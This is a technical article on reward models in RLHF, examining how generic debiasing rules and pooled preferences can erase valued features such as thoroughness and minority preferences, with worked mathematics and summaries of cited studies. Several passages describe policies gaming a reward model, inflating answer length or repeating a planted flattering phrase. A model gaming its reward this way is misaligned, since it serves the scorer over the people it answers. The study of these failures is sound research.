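# How generic debiasing of reward models can erase minority preferences and partly genuine features

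## Reward models, generic debiasing and the signals at risk

A reward model is a neural network, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, that gives an answer a numerical score. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the procedure into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now only one stage in building a chatbot, but it handles the qualities that nobody can check mechanically, such as tone or how much detail a question deserves.

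People's choices reflect incidental habits as well as judgements. For example, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that annotators in several preference datasets tend to pick the longer of two answers, and a reward model trained on their choices can end up rewarding length itself. Developers can correct for a specific cue such as length, or they can apply a general rule that names no cue, such as preferring simple explanations, compressing what the model retains, or keeping only what holds across data sources. General rules are attractive because nobody can list every incidental habit in advance. But a developer who relies on one never decides whether what it removes was incidental, so it may also remove something people wanted.

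### From choices to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label that records which answer a person preferred. Lambert gives two example answers to the question of how to sleep better. The short one advises a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. The long one also recommends getting morning light, getting up when sleep won't come, and seeing a clinician if the trouble persists. It adds headings, a joke and a closing rule that repeats its advice. If an annotator prefers the long answer, the label doesn't show whether they preferred it for the advice about morning light or for the headings.

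To turn such labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$,

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model $r$ to minimise the average of

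$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all the pairs. This is ordinary maximum likelihood, and it rewards anything that helps to predict the label. If longer answers win more often than the rest of their content would explain, a bonus for length lowers the loss.

The language model in training, which the technical literature calls the policy, then learns to score highly. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, write the standard objective as

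$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]\,\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the KL term measures how far the one has moved from the other. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A small error in the reward model can grow at this stage, because the policy can collect a bonus for length on every prompt it meets. *Reward Bias Substitution* reviews earlier work in which policies came to write answers longer than anything typical of their training data.

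### What makes a feature spurious

The literature defines spurious features in two ways, one based on value and the other on stability. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines them as features that correlate with the labels but are irrelevant to what people actually prefer, such as length. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. These definitions classify some features differently. A preference for case citations that only lawyers hold is valued but unstable. If every annotator favors confident phrasing, that bias is stable, even though nobody would defend it on reflection. Stability is therefore at most a clue to whether a feature is valued. Because value is what matters for what people lose, a spurious feature here means a property of answers that predicts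 the label without being valued.

Many measurable properties are partly genuine features, meaning that they are partly spurious and partly valued. Length, for example, reflects both thoroughness and padding. The literature does not always account for this. Li and colleagues observe that people usually prefer detailed answers and that detail takes more words, yet they count length among the biases unrelated to quality.

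*One Bias After Another* (2026) defines its target more exactly. Scores should not differ because of length when correctness stays fixed, but the paper explicitly does not ask for indifference to length in general. The test uses school mathematics problems, where a language model can stretch a correct solution to several hundred words without making it less correct. An annotator or reward model that prefers a wrong answer, short or long, to a right one has plainly made a mistake. With sleep advice, nothing comparable stays fixed, because lengthening the advice probably changes what it tells the reader.

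### Three rules that name no cue

A generic debiasing prior is a training rule meant to remove spurious features without naming them. The oldest idea is a penalty on complexity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest two-part description of the training data:

$$\mathcal{J}(p, D) = L(p) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} -\log p(y \mid x).$$

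Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the model $p$, and the sum is the number of bits needed to write down the labels once the model is known. They study classifiers, but a reward model is a classifier of pairs, and replacing $p(y\mid x)$ with the Bradley-Terry probability turns the sum into the loss given above. The penalty should help if a spurious cue adds more bits to the description of the model than it saves in the description of the labels.

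Some evidence supports the worry behind this rule. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared a larger and a smaller reward model on control tasks rather than language tasks. The larger model was closer to the true reward than the smaller one in situations from its training data, but much further from it in the situations that arose once reinforcement learning began.

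Yet a complexity penalty may do the reverse of what the developer hoped, keeping the padding and dropping the thoroughness. Cues such as length are often the simplest features available, since a single count captures them, whereas thoroughness has no such short description. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports networks that relied only on the simplest feature in synthetic data. Scrambling that feature reduced their performance to chance, while scrambling all the complex features left their ranking of examples perfect.

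Marty and colleagues call simplicity a double-edged sword, and they say that whether it hurts depends on the amount of data. With few examples, the fixed complexity penalty $L(p)$ dominates and the learner uses a simple shortcut. With more, the gain in prediction justifies a more complex and more robust rule. With more still, it justifies a rule that identifies which source an example came from and uses that source's peculiarities. They consider this last step dangerous because the peculiarities may not hold in a new setting. For a reward model, however, the same step can be desirable, because the model can recognise a legal question and apply the preferences of people who ask legal questions.

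The information bottleneck limits what the model retains about its input, whatever the complexity of the rule it applies afterwards. In *InfoRM*, Miao and colleagues train a reward model to maximise

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the input, $Y$ the preference label, $S$ the internal representation from which the model computes its score, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells about another. The first term rewards the representation for predicting the label. The second penalises whatever it retains about the answers beyond that. In practice the encoder outputs a blurred point (a Gaussian distribution), and each answer adds a cost that grows as this distribution departs from a fixed default. The rule should help because a model with limited room will drop details that do not earn their place by predicting preferences. A later paper on the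 same method, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), states the aim in nearly the same terms: keep what is relevant to human preference and filter out the rest.

The objective measures relevance to $Y$, the label in the data set, and length helps predict that label. Li and colleagues therefore object that general compression cannot guarantee the removal of a bias, because nothing in the objective constrains the biased attribute. They are promoting a rival method, but the formula supports their objection. A bottleneck will most readily discard features that predict few labels, whether or not anyone values them.

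The third rule is an invariance penalty, and it needs data that arrive in separate sources: different annotator pools, say, or different subject areas. Arjovsky and colleagues start from photographs of cows. If green pasture appears behind 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in another, the link between pasture and cows is strong but it varies, and a classifier should ignore it. They ask for a representation on which one and the same predictor is optimal in every source, and approximate this with

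$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w\mid w=1} R^e(w\cdot\Phi) \right\|^2 .$$

$R^e$ is the average loss in source $e$. For a reward model, $\Phi$ is the score, and the penalty is zero when rescaling all the scores would not lower the loss in any source.

Suppose a score gives a fixed bonus to the longer answer and nothing else, and the training data come from two data sources of equal size, in which the longer answer wins 80% and 60% of the time. Plain training on the pooled data sets the bonus at about 0.85, which matches a 70% win rate. A bonus of 1.39 would fit the first source better and 0.41 would fit the second better, so both contribute to the penalty. A large enough $\lambda$ drives the bonus to zero. This is how the rule should help, since accidental cues tend to vary from source to source. But the calculation would be the same if the bonus went to the answer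 that cites its sources, so the rule would remove that bonus too.

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) says the method is meant to discard every correlation specific to one environment as spurious. Mathematically, the method is slightly less strict. If the prompt reveals which environment it came from, a flexible model can award 1.39 in one environment and 0.41 in the other, and the penalty vanishes. The preferences most at risk from the penalty are those whose source can't be identified from the text, such as the habits of a particular annotator pool.

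Invariance can also lower accuracy. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted shortcuts in three text-classification data sets and trained classifiers with and without the invariance penalty. The penalised classifiers lost between 2.2 and 11.7 percentage points of accuracy on data like the training data, but gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points when the shortcut reversed. The experimenters knew that the planted cues were worthless. When they turned to actors' names, which carry meaning, they had to calibrate the strength of the penalty carefully.

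### Named corrections, and how far their results carry

A named correction targets a feature that the developer has chosen in advance. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap, exclamation marks and bold text. Most of these are simple counts, which makes them easy to correct by name but also means that a complexity penalty does little to discourage a model from using them. Li and colleagues' method uses the mathematics of the information bottleneck, but penalises only the information that the predicted preference carries about a listed attribute.

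Some corrections for a named feature are also called "invariance" methods, so they can be confused with the generic penalty of Arjovsky and colleagues. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) want scores that would stay the same if a chosen factor, such as length, were different. They sort answers into bins by length and penalise differences between the bins' distributions of scores. The developer chooses the factor, and data sources don't have to disagree about it. The generic penalty relies on disagreement between sources and doesn't identify the feature.

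Much of the experimental evidence that debiasing removes valued signal comes from corrections that target a named feature, so it applies to generic priors only by inference. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites results by Bu and colleagues (2025) on two length corrections. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy in predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. These results are good evidence that length carries signal worth keeping, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a bottleneck, which might leave length alone because length predicts the label so well.

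### What can go missing, and against what baseline

Generic debiasing puts partly genuine features at risk because a rule that suppresses the measured property also suppresses the part of it that people value. It also threatens minority preferences, which are stable tastes that only a small share of users hold or that apply only in some domains. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a generic rule can exclude these preferences. When no spurious feature is named, the paper's theory recovers only the factors that influence every labeller's judgements. If one labeller responds to factors 1 to 4 and another to factors 3 to 5, it recovers factors 3 and 4. To treat the shared factors as the legitimate ones, the theory has to assume that every labeller cares about every legitimate factor and that no spurious factor influences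 all labellers. A taste that only some people hold violates the first assumption and is therefore excluded.

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a bias towards simplicity can harm some groups purely because their examples are more complex for the model, even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut.

Rare but valuable qualities, such as a correct warning about a drug interaction, are also at risk. Such a warning may decide very few preference pairs, and both the Bradley-Terry loss and the bottleneck average over pairs without giving high-stakes pairs more weight.

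Preference signal can also disappear before any debiasing, through pooling loss, which happens when one reward is fitted to people who disagree. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the long answer about sleep and 20% prefer the short one, and nothing in the prompt tells the two groups apart. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the long answer's reward is higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The minority's choices narrow the gap, but the long answer still scores higher for everybody, so the policy will learn to write it.

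The loss of a signal can be blamed on a prior only if the same model, trained on the same data without the prior, would have kept the signal. Any other loss is pooling loss. For example, if the 20% had asked for brevity in their prompts, a plain reward model could have learned to favour short answers for them. If a complexity penalty then removed this extra rule, the penalty would be to blame. Ordinary training already leans towards simple features, so the plain model is not a neutral baseline, and the comparison measures only the further loss that the added penalty causes.

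## Mathematical results on features that are partly genuine

A simple mathematical model can show what is lost by suppressing a partly genuine feature. Suppose that an answer's length $L$ is the sum of two independent parts: thoroughness $T$, which readers value, and padding $P$, which they neither like nor dislike. Both are measured relative to their averages, in units that give $T$ a variance of 1, and $P$ has variance $v$. The true reward is $T$. The larger $v$ is, the more of the variation in length comes from padding rather than thoroughness.

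### Making a reward uncorrelated with length

Imagine a developer whose reward model is already perfect, so that $r = T$. Its scores still have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1+v}$ with length, because thorough answers are longer. The developer mistakes this for length bias and removes it by subtracting the best linear prediction of the score from length. The covariance of $T$ and $L$ is 1 and the variance of $L$ is $1+v$, so the prediction is $L/(1+v)$, which leaves

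$$r' = T - \frac{L}{1+v} = \frac{vT - P}{1+v}.$$

The new score has no correlation with length, since the contributions of $T$ and $P$ to the covariance cancel. Its covariance with $T$ is $v/(1+v)$, and its variance is also $v/(1+v)$, so

$$\mathrm{corr}(r', T) = \sqrt{\frac{v}{1+v}}.$$

This is 0.71 at $v = 1$ and 0.45 at $v = 0.25$. The more genuine length is, the more damage the correction does.

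Padding also gets a negative weight, although readers don't mind it. At $v = 0.25$ the corrected score is $0.2T - 0.8P$. An answer with one more unit each of thoroughness and padding than another answer is better, but it scores 0.6 lower. A policy trained on this score gains four times as much by cutting a unit of padding as by adding a unit of thoroughness.

If $T$ and $P$ are normally distributed, the corrected score picks the more thorough of two random answers 75% of the time at $v = 1$ and 65% of the time at $v = 0.25$. Picking the longer answer would be right 75% and 85% of the time, respectively. At $v = 0.25$, the correction therefore makes a perfect reward model less accurate than length alone.

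A more sophisticated correction can't do better. Write $T = L/(1+v) + e$, where $e$ is the part of thoroughness that length doesn't predict. If a reward $f$ is uncorrelated with $L$, all of its covariance with $T$ must come from $e$, whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{v/(1+v)}$. The correlation of $f$ with $T$ therefore can't exceed $\sqrt{v/(1+v)}$. This limit also holds for nonlinear rewards and for any training method that makes scores uncorrelated with length, including a bottleneck or an invariance penalty if it has that effect.

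Real reward models are imperfect, and the correction might still be worthwhile if the model started out badly biased. Let the starting reward be $T + bP$, where $b$ lies between 0 and 1, so that the model rewards padding, but less than it rewards thoroughness. Subtracting the length prediction gives $(1-b)(vT - P)/(1+v)$, which ranks answers the same way whatever $b$ was. Comparing the correlations before and after the correction shows that it helps only if $b > 1/v$. At $v = 4$, it helps any model with $b$ above 0.25. If padding varies less than thoroughness, so that $v$ is below 1, the correction makes every such model worse.

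A partial correction does much less harm. Subtracting half as much from the perfect reward leaves its correlation with thoroughness at 0.95, both at $v = 1$ and at $v = 0.25$. The harm also depends on the assumption that readers are indifferent to padding. If a unit of padding annoys them $1/v$ times as much as a unit of thoroughness pleases them, the true reward is already uncorrelated with length and the correction changes nothing. At $v = 0.25$, padding would have to annoy them four times as much per unit, which seems like a lot.

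Developers do train towards this target. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a small network that predicts the reward from length alone, then add the correlation between the reward and this prediction to the reward model's training loss. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the true correlation may not be zero, since people often favour detailed answers and some prompts ask for them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a nearly flat reward as a success, reporting that the average score of the chosen answers had a standard deviation of only 0.03 across length bins. Those answers were to mathematical problems, where a flat reward is easier to defend than it would be for advice about sleep.

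### Choosing what to hold fixed

Zero correlation with length is a marginal requirement, which compares long answers with short ones regardless of how else they differ. A conditional requirement compares only answers that are alike in some respect. The obvious choice here is to compare equally thorough answers and require that their scores not depend on length. A reward $aT + bP$ meets this requirement only if $b = 0$. This rules out every reward that favors padding but allows the perfect reward, so nothing of value is lost. However, somebody has to measure thoroughness, and a developer who could do that reliably would already have much of what the reward model is meant to provide.

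One way around the problem is to generate answers that differ only in length. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to change the length of answers but keep their meaning, for instance by adding filler or cutting repeated sentences. They also had it write versions of the same length with different content, for instance by leaving out details. When most of the length changes reversed a reward model's preference between two answers, Kim and colleagues attributed the preference to length bias, which they found in 47% of 49,861 pairs. They then retrained the reward model on the rewritten answers. A policy trained with it wrote answers about half as long as before and won 32.6% of comparisons against a reference model, up from 28.5%.

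That is encouraging, because a policy that had only lost its thoroughness would probably have won less often. But the method assumes that content and length can be cleanly separated, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and it relies on the rewriting model to separate them. It can be unclear, for example, whether a closing sentence that repeats the main advice is padding or helps a tired reader. Their tests of the reward model itself don't settle whether thoroughness survived. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, its average accuracy went from 48.6% to 50.6%, where random guessing would get 50%.

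Other methods avoid rewriting and put a statistical penalty on ordinary data. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out when that penalty should be marginal and when it should be conditional. Their goal is a prediction $f$ that would have been the same if some attribute $Z$, such as length, had been different:

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

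where $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been with $Z$ set to $z$. Nobody observes both versions of a text, so they derived what such a prediction must look like in the data that people do observe.

Which independence condition a counterfactually invariant prediction must satisfy depends on how the data arose. Suppose the text causes the label, as when an annotator reads an answer and then judges it. If $Z$ and the label are associated because of a hidden common cause, the prediction must be marginally independent of $Z$. An example is a review site where book reviews are more upbeat than other reviews and book buyers are also more likely to mark reviews as helpful. If the association instead comes from how the examples were selected, and is purely spurious, the prediction must be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label. The same rule applies when the label causes the text,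 as when a reviewer settles on a star rating and then writes the review. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and Veitch and colleagues warn that imposing the wrong one may discard more information than necessary.

The conditional rule holds the label fixed, which is much easier than holding thoroughness fixed but less protective. If annotators in the thoroughness and padding example always choose the more thorough of two random answers, the longer answers among those chosen are still more thorough on average, so even the perfect reward violates the rule. Assuming normal distributions, the table shows the correlation with true quality that a linear reward retains under each requirement, along with the correlation for length itself.

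| Variance of padding | Length used as the reward | No correlation with length overall | No correlation among chosen or among rejected answers | No correlation at equal thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1 |

Thoroughness is a problem for the theory whether length causes it or the two share a cause. Length can cause thoroughness when a writer who has to fill 500 words adds more detail. Veitch and colleagues give the similar example of an enthusiastic reviewer whose longer, more detailed review is more helpful. A counterfactually invariant prediction must ignore this extra detail by definition, and they prove that it does so even when the detail would be useful in every domain. Thoroughness and length can also share a cause, such as a capable model that writes longer, more thorough answers. An invariant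 reward could then keep thoroughness, but the penalty would still suppress it, because the penalty acts on the correlation regardless of its cause. Veitch and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

Their experiments used classifiers built from BERT, an older language model. In one of them, matching the penalty to the data's causal structure lowered the rate at which an irrelevant edit changed the prediction to 1.4%. The mismatched penalty got this rate no lower than 2.8% and also reduced accuracy a lot. Wang and colleagues later applied both penalties to reward models, with less clear-cut results. They planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the chosen answer of 80% of their training pairs and in the rejected answer of the rest. After ordinary training, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The marginal penalty lowered this to 62.6%,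 and the penalty conditional on the label to 19.8%.

The conditional penalty looks much better there, but the phrase was designed to be worthless. Wang and colleagues then used film reviews with a planted link between topic and sentiment. On reviews that mentioned the topic, the conditional penalty cut average accuracy from 74% to 58%, while the marginal penalty raised it to 88%. On shoe reviews, the conditional penalty gave higher accuracy throughout. They planted the link in both data sets in the same way, by filtering the reviews, so there is no obvious reason for the difference in the causal theory. A developer who relied on the theory alone could easily have picked the worse penalty.

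### Deleting the feature and leaving everything else

A developer could impose a weaker requirement than zero correlation by deleting the length count from the model's inputs while still letting the model use anything that correlates with length. In the example above, this would do no harm if the model had already learned to recognise thoroughness. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed that deletion can still do harm when the training data leave some valued qualities untested.

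The analysis uses linear regression without noise. A vector $z$ of core features determines the target exactly, $y = \theta^\top z$. The spurious feature is also a function of the core features, $s = \beta^\top z$, so deleting it loses no information. There are fewer training examples than core features, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. The analysis assumes that the learner picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, because earlier work found that gradient descent tends towards such solutions.

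The smallest case has two core features and one training example. As an illustration, let $z_1$ be the number of practical tips in an answer and $z_2$ the number of warnings, each worth 2 points. Length is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, so $\alpha$ is the ratio of a warning's word count to a tip's. The training answer contains one tip and no warnings, so its length is 1 and its value is 2.

Without length, the learner gives tips a weight of 2 and warnings a weight of 0, since it has no evidence about warnings. With length available, it can reach the same value of 2 by giving a weight of 1 to tips and 1 to length. The sum of squares is then 2 rather than 4, so it prefers this solution. Its prediction for a new answer is

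$$z_1 + s = z_1 + (z_1 + \alpha z_2) = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2.$$

Warnings now earn $\alpha$ points each because they make the answer longer, although no training example showed that anyone wanted them. The correct weight is 2. The model with length is off by $|\alpha - 2|$ and the model without it is off by 2, so deleting length increases the error whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4. Keeping a partly genuine feature can therefore preserve some reward for a quality whose value doesn't show up in the training data, because the quality tends to occur with the feature. If warnings are more than four times as long as tips, the model with length gives them so much excess weight that deleting length reduces the error.

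Add a third feature, also worth 2 points, that shortens the answer, and deletion helps and hurts at once. Khani and Liang use $\beta = (1, 2, -2)$ with the same kind of training example. The model with the spurious feature weights the second feature correctly at 2 but gives the third a weight of $-2$. Without the spurious feature, both weights are 0. People whose answers differ mainly in the second feature lose from the deletion, and people whose answers differ mainly in the third gain. (The paper's prose swaps the two features.)

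Proposition 1 in the paper covers the general case. Let $\Pi$ project onto the directions in which the training examples vary, let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the core features in the test data or in any group of interest, and write $M = (I-\Pi)\Sigma(I-\Pi)$ for the variation in directions that training never covered. The learner gives the spurious feature the weight

$$\hat w = \frac{\beta^\top \Pi\, \theta}{1 + \beta^\top \Pi\, \beta},$$

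and the error with the feature minus the error without it is

$$\hat w^2\, \beta^\top M \beta \;-\; 2\hat w\, \beta^\top M \theta.$$

Deletion hurts when this is negative, which requires $\hat w$ and $\beta^\top M\theta$ to have the same sign, and $|\hat w|$ to be less than $2|\beta^\top M\theta| / \beta^\top M\beta$. The spurious feature and the target must therefore be related in the same direction in the unseen part of the data as in the seen part, and the learned weight must not be too large for the unseen part. For length, if longer answers were better in training, they must broadly also be better on the qualities that training missed. We can't tell from the training data alone whether they are.

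### Balanced data and substitute cues

Balancing the data is a common remedy for a spurious feature. For example, a developer might choose preference pairs so that the longer answer wins exactly half the time, hoping to keep the reward model from using length. Khani and Liang prove that balancing the data does not guarantee that the model will ignore the feature or that deleting the feature is safe.

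One example has four core features with true weights $\theta = (1, 0, 1, 0)$, and a spurious feature with $\beta = (1, 1, -1, -1)$. The two training examples are $(1,0,0,0)$, with a target of 1, and $(0,1,0,0)$, with a target of 0. The spurious feature equals 1 in both, so it carries no information about the target. The learner still gives it a weight of $1/3$, because this reduces the sum of squared weights from 1 to $2/3$.

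On the paper's two test examples, $(0,2,1,0)$ and $(0,2,0,1)$, the mean squared error is 0.94 with the spurious feature and 0.5 without it, so deletion helps. On $(0,0,1,-2)$ and $(-1,1,1,-2)$, the error is 0.44 with the feature and 1 without it, so deletion hurts. In both cases the spurious feature and the target take exactly the same values as in training, so any statistic computed from only these two would be the same in both cases. The effect of deletion depends on the other features, which a developer who balances on length leaves out.

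Deleting one feature can also increase the model's reliance on another. Suppose that length and the number of bullet points both correlate with quality in the training data. The model spreads its weight across both, so if the developer deletes length, the model puts more weight on bullet points. In Khani and Liang's numerical example, the weight on the remaining spurious feature rises from $2/3$ to 1. The implied weight on one core feature moves from $-2$ to $-3$, further from its true value of 2, while the implied weight on another moves closer to its true value, from $-2$ to 0.

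### Results by group

Khani and Liang then tested whether nonlinear models behave the same way. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they trained a small neural network with 1,000 labelled examples to detect lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Deleting the earrings feature lowered average accuracy by one percentage point, but the change varied widely across groups. The last column of the table shows the results for their proposed remedy.

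| People in the photographs | Share of the data | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it | Accuracy after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

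The smallest group gained the most, by 26 points. The losses fell on the people for whom the usual association between earrings and lipstick held, who made up two thirds of the CelebA data. Deletion harms whoever benefited from the association, so these results don't support a simple claim that it harms minorities. Deletion also makes the model more robust. When Khani and Liang set the earrings feature to its worst value for each photograph, the accuracy of the model that used it fell to 66.7%.

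Khani and Liang's experiment on toxic comments comes closer to a partly genuine feature. They took 11,000 Wikipedia comments that contained one of 17 identity terms, such as "gay" or "black", labelled 500 of them for training, and compared models with and without access to the terms. Removing the terms lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. It also narrowed the largest gap in accuracy between identity terms, from 70.1 to 28.4 points for toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points for harmless ones. But for comments that mentioned "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic comments and rose by 19 on harmless ones. The word had led the model to flag harmless comments wrongly, but it had also helped the model catch abuse. Khani and Liang noticed that some comments are toxic about one identity and not about another, so the term matters to the judgement. They also found biased labels. For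 example, annotators had marked as toxic a comment saying that a user was gay.

These experiments are from 2020 and used small models with very few labels, so the exact figures are of historical interest only. Later work on larger models also found that average accuracy can stay stable while accuracy on subsets of the data changes substantially. When Zhao and colleagues applied their length correction to a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the annotator preferred the longer answer, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% where the annotator preferred the shorter one. With Gemma2-9B, accuracy fell by 12 points on the first group and rose by 19 on the second.

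Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to the model no longer relying on a shortcut, and they point out that policies trained with the corrected model did better on several benchmarks. They may well be right, but a model that had become less sensitive to thoroughness would show the same kind of fall, and splitting the pairs by which answer was longer can't separate the two explanations.

### Which assumptions carry over to reward models

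Khani and Liang's argument depends most on the assumption that training leaves some directions unseen, and this assumption carries over well to reward models. Zhao and colleagues trained their 7- and 9-billion-parameter reward models on 30,000 preference pairs, and no data set of that size can cover every quality that somebody might want in an answer. More data should help. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, Khani and Liang found that the gap between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. This is reassuring for qualities that appear often in preference pairs, but much less so for rare ones.

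Other assumptions of the theory fit reward modeling badly. It assumes noise-free data and a learner that fits every example exactly, whereas annotators disagree with each other and Zhao and colleagues made only one pass over their data. It also uses squared error instead of the Bradley-Terry loss. Perhaps more importantly, its learner has no prior information about unseen features and gives them a weight of zero. A reward model starts from a language model pretrained on a lot of text about warnings and their usefulness, so it may score warnings highly without relying on length. Deletion would then be less harmful than the theory suggests, though pretraining may not cover every valued quality equally well.

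By contrast, the assumption that a developer can delete the feature cleanly understates the harm. In the regression, $s$ is a separate input, so removing it leaves the core features untouched. A reward model receives the whole text, so it always has access to the length. To stop it from using length, a developer has to alter its scores or its internal representation, which may also damage its representation of thoroughness. Khani and Liang deliberately exclude this damage from their analysis, so any such damage adds to the harm they prove.

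It also undermines their remedy, robust self-training. The model that uses the spurious feature first labels a large set of unlabelled examples. A second model, without access to the feature, then learns from these labels together with the original ones. In the linear theory, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first. In the example with tips and warnings, the second model would learn the weights 2 and $\alpha$ directly. On CelebA, robust self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept nearly all of the smallest group's gain. On toxic comments, it recovered about half the loss.

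The second model counts as robust because changing $s$ while holding $z$ fixed no longer affects its prediction. Unlike an earrings label, which can change while the photograph stays the same, an answer's length can't change unless its text does. If a plain reward model labelled new answers and a second one learned from those labels, the second could learn to reward length as well as warnings. Self-training would preserve the valued signal, but the developer would have no reason to expect it to remove the bonus for padding.

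## Mathematical results on minority preferences and rare qualities

The calculations so far assumed that all readers want the same thing. Real readers disagree, and some qualities matter only in a small share of conversations. This section covers pooling loss first, because a generic prior can only remove what remains after pooling.

### One reward for people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. Its hypothetical example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This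 slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the students who need the grant to afford college.

Suppose that mentioning the grant makes an answer 10 points better for the 20% of students with low incomes and 1 point worse for everyone else. The average benefit is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points, so a developer who cares about the average should want the mention. But annotators only report which answer they prefer. Since 80% of them choose the answer without the grant, the fitted reward favours it by 1.39, just as it favoured the long answer about sleep. The gap would be the same if the mention were worth 1,000 points to the low-income students.

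With more than two answers, the result is no longer a simple majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} P(a \succ b).$$

$A$ is the set of candidate answers, and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. A tie counts as half, and so does $a$ against itself. The proof rests on the fact that, at the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

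$$\sum_{b \in A} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \in A} P(a \succ b).$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count times the number of answers. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces this identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, but the early derivations all assumed that one underlying reward generated the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't need that assumption, though they do assume unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

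An example from their proofs has three answers and three groups of annotators. The last row adds the scores that a Bradley-Terry fit would produce, with C set to zero.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of annotators | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Fitted reward | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

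Answer A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of annotators prefer it to either alternative. The reward model still ranks B first, because 90% of annotators prefer B to C. If the developer had compared only A and B, A would have scored higher than B by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Whether a preference survives pooling can therefore depend on which other answers the developer sampled.

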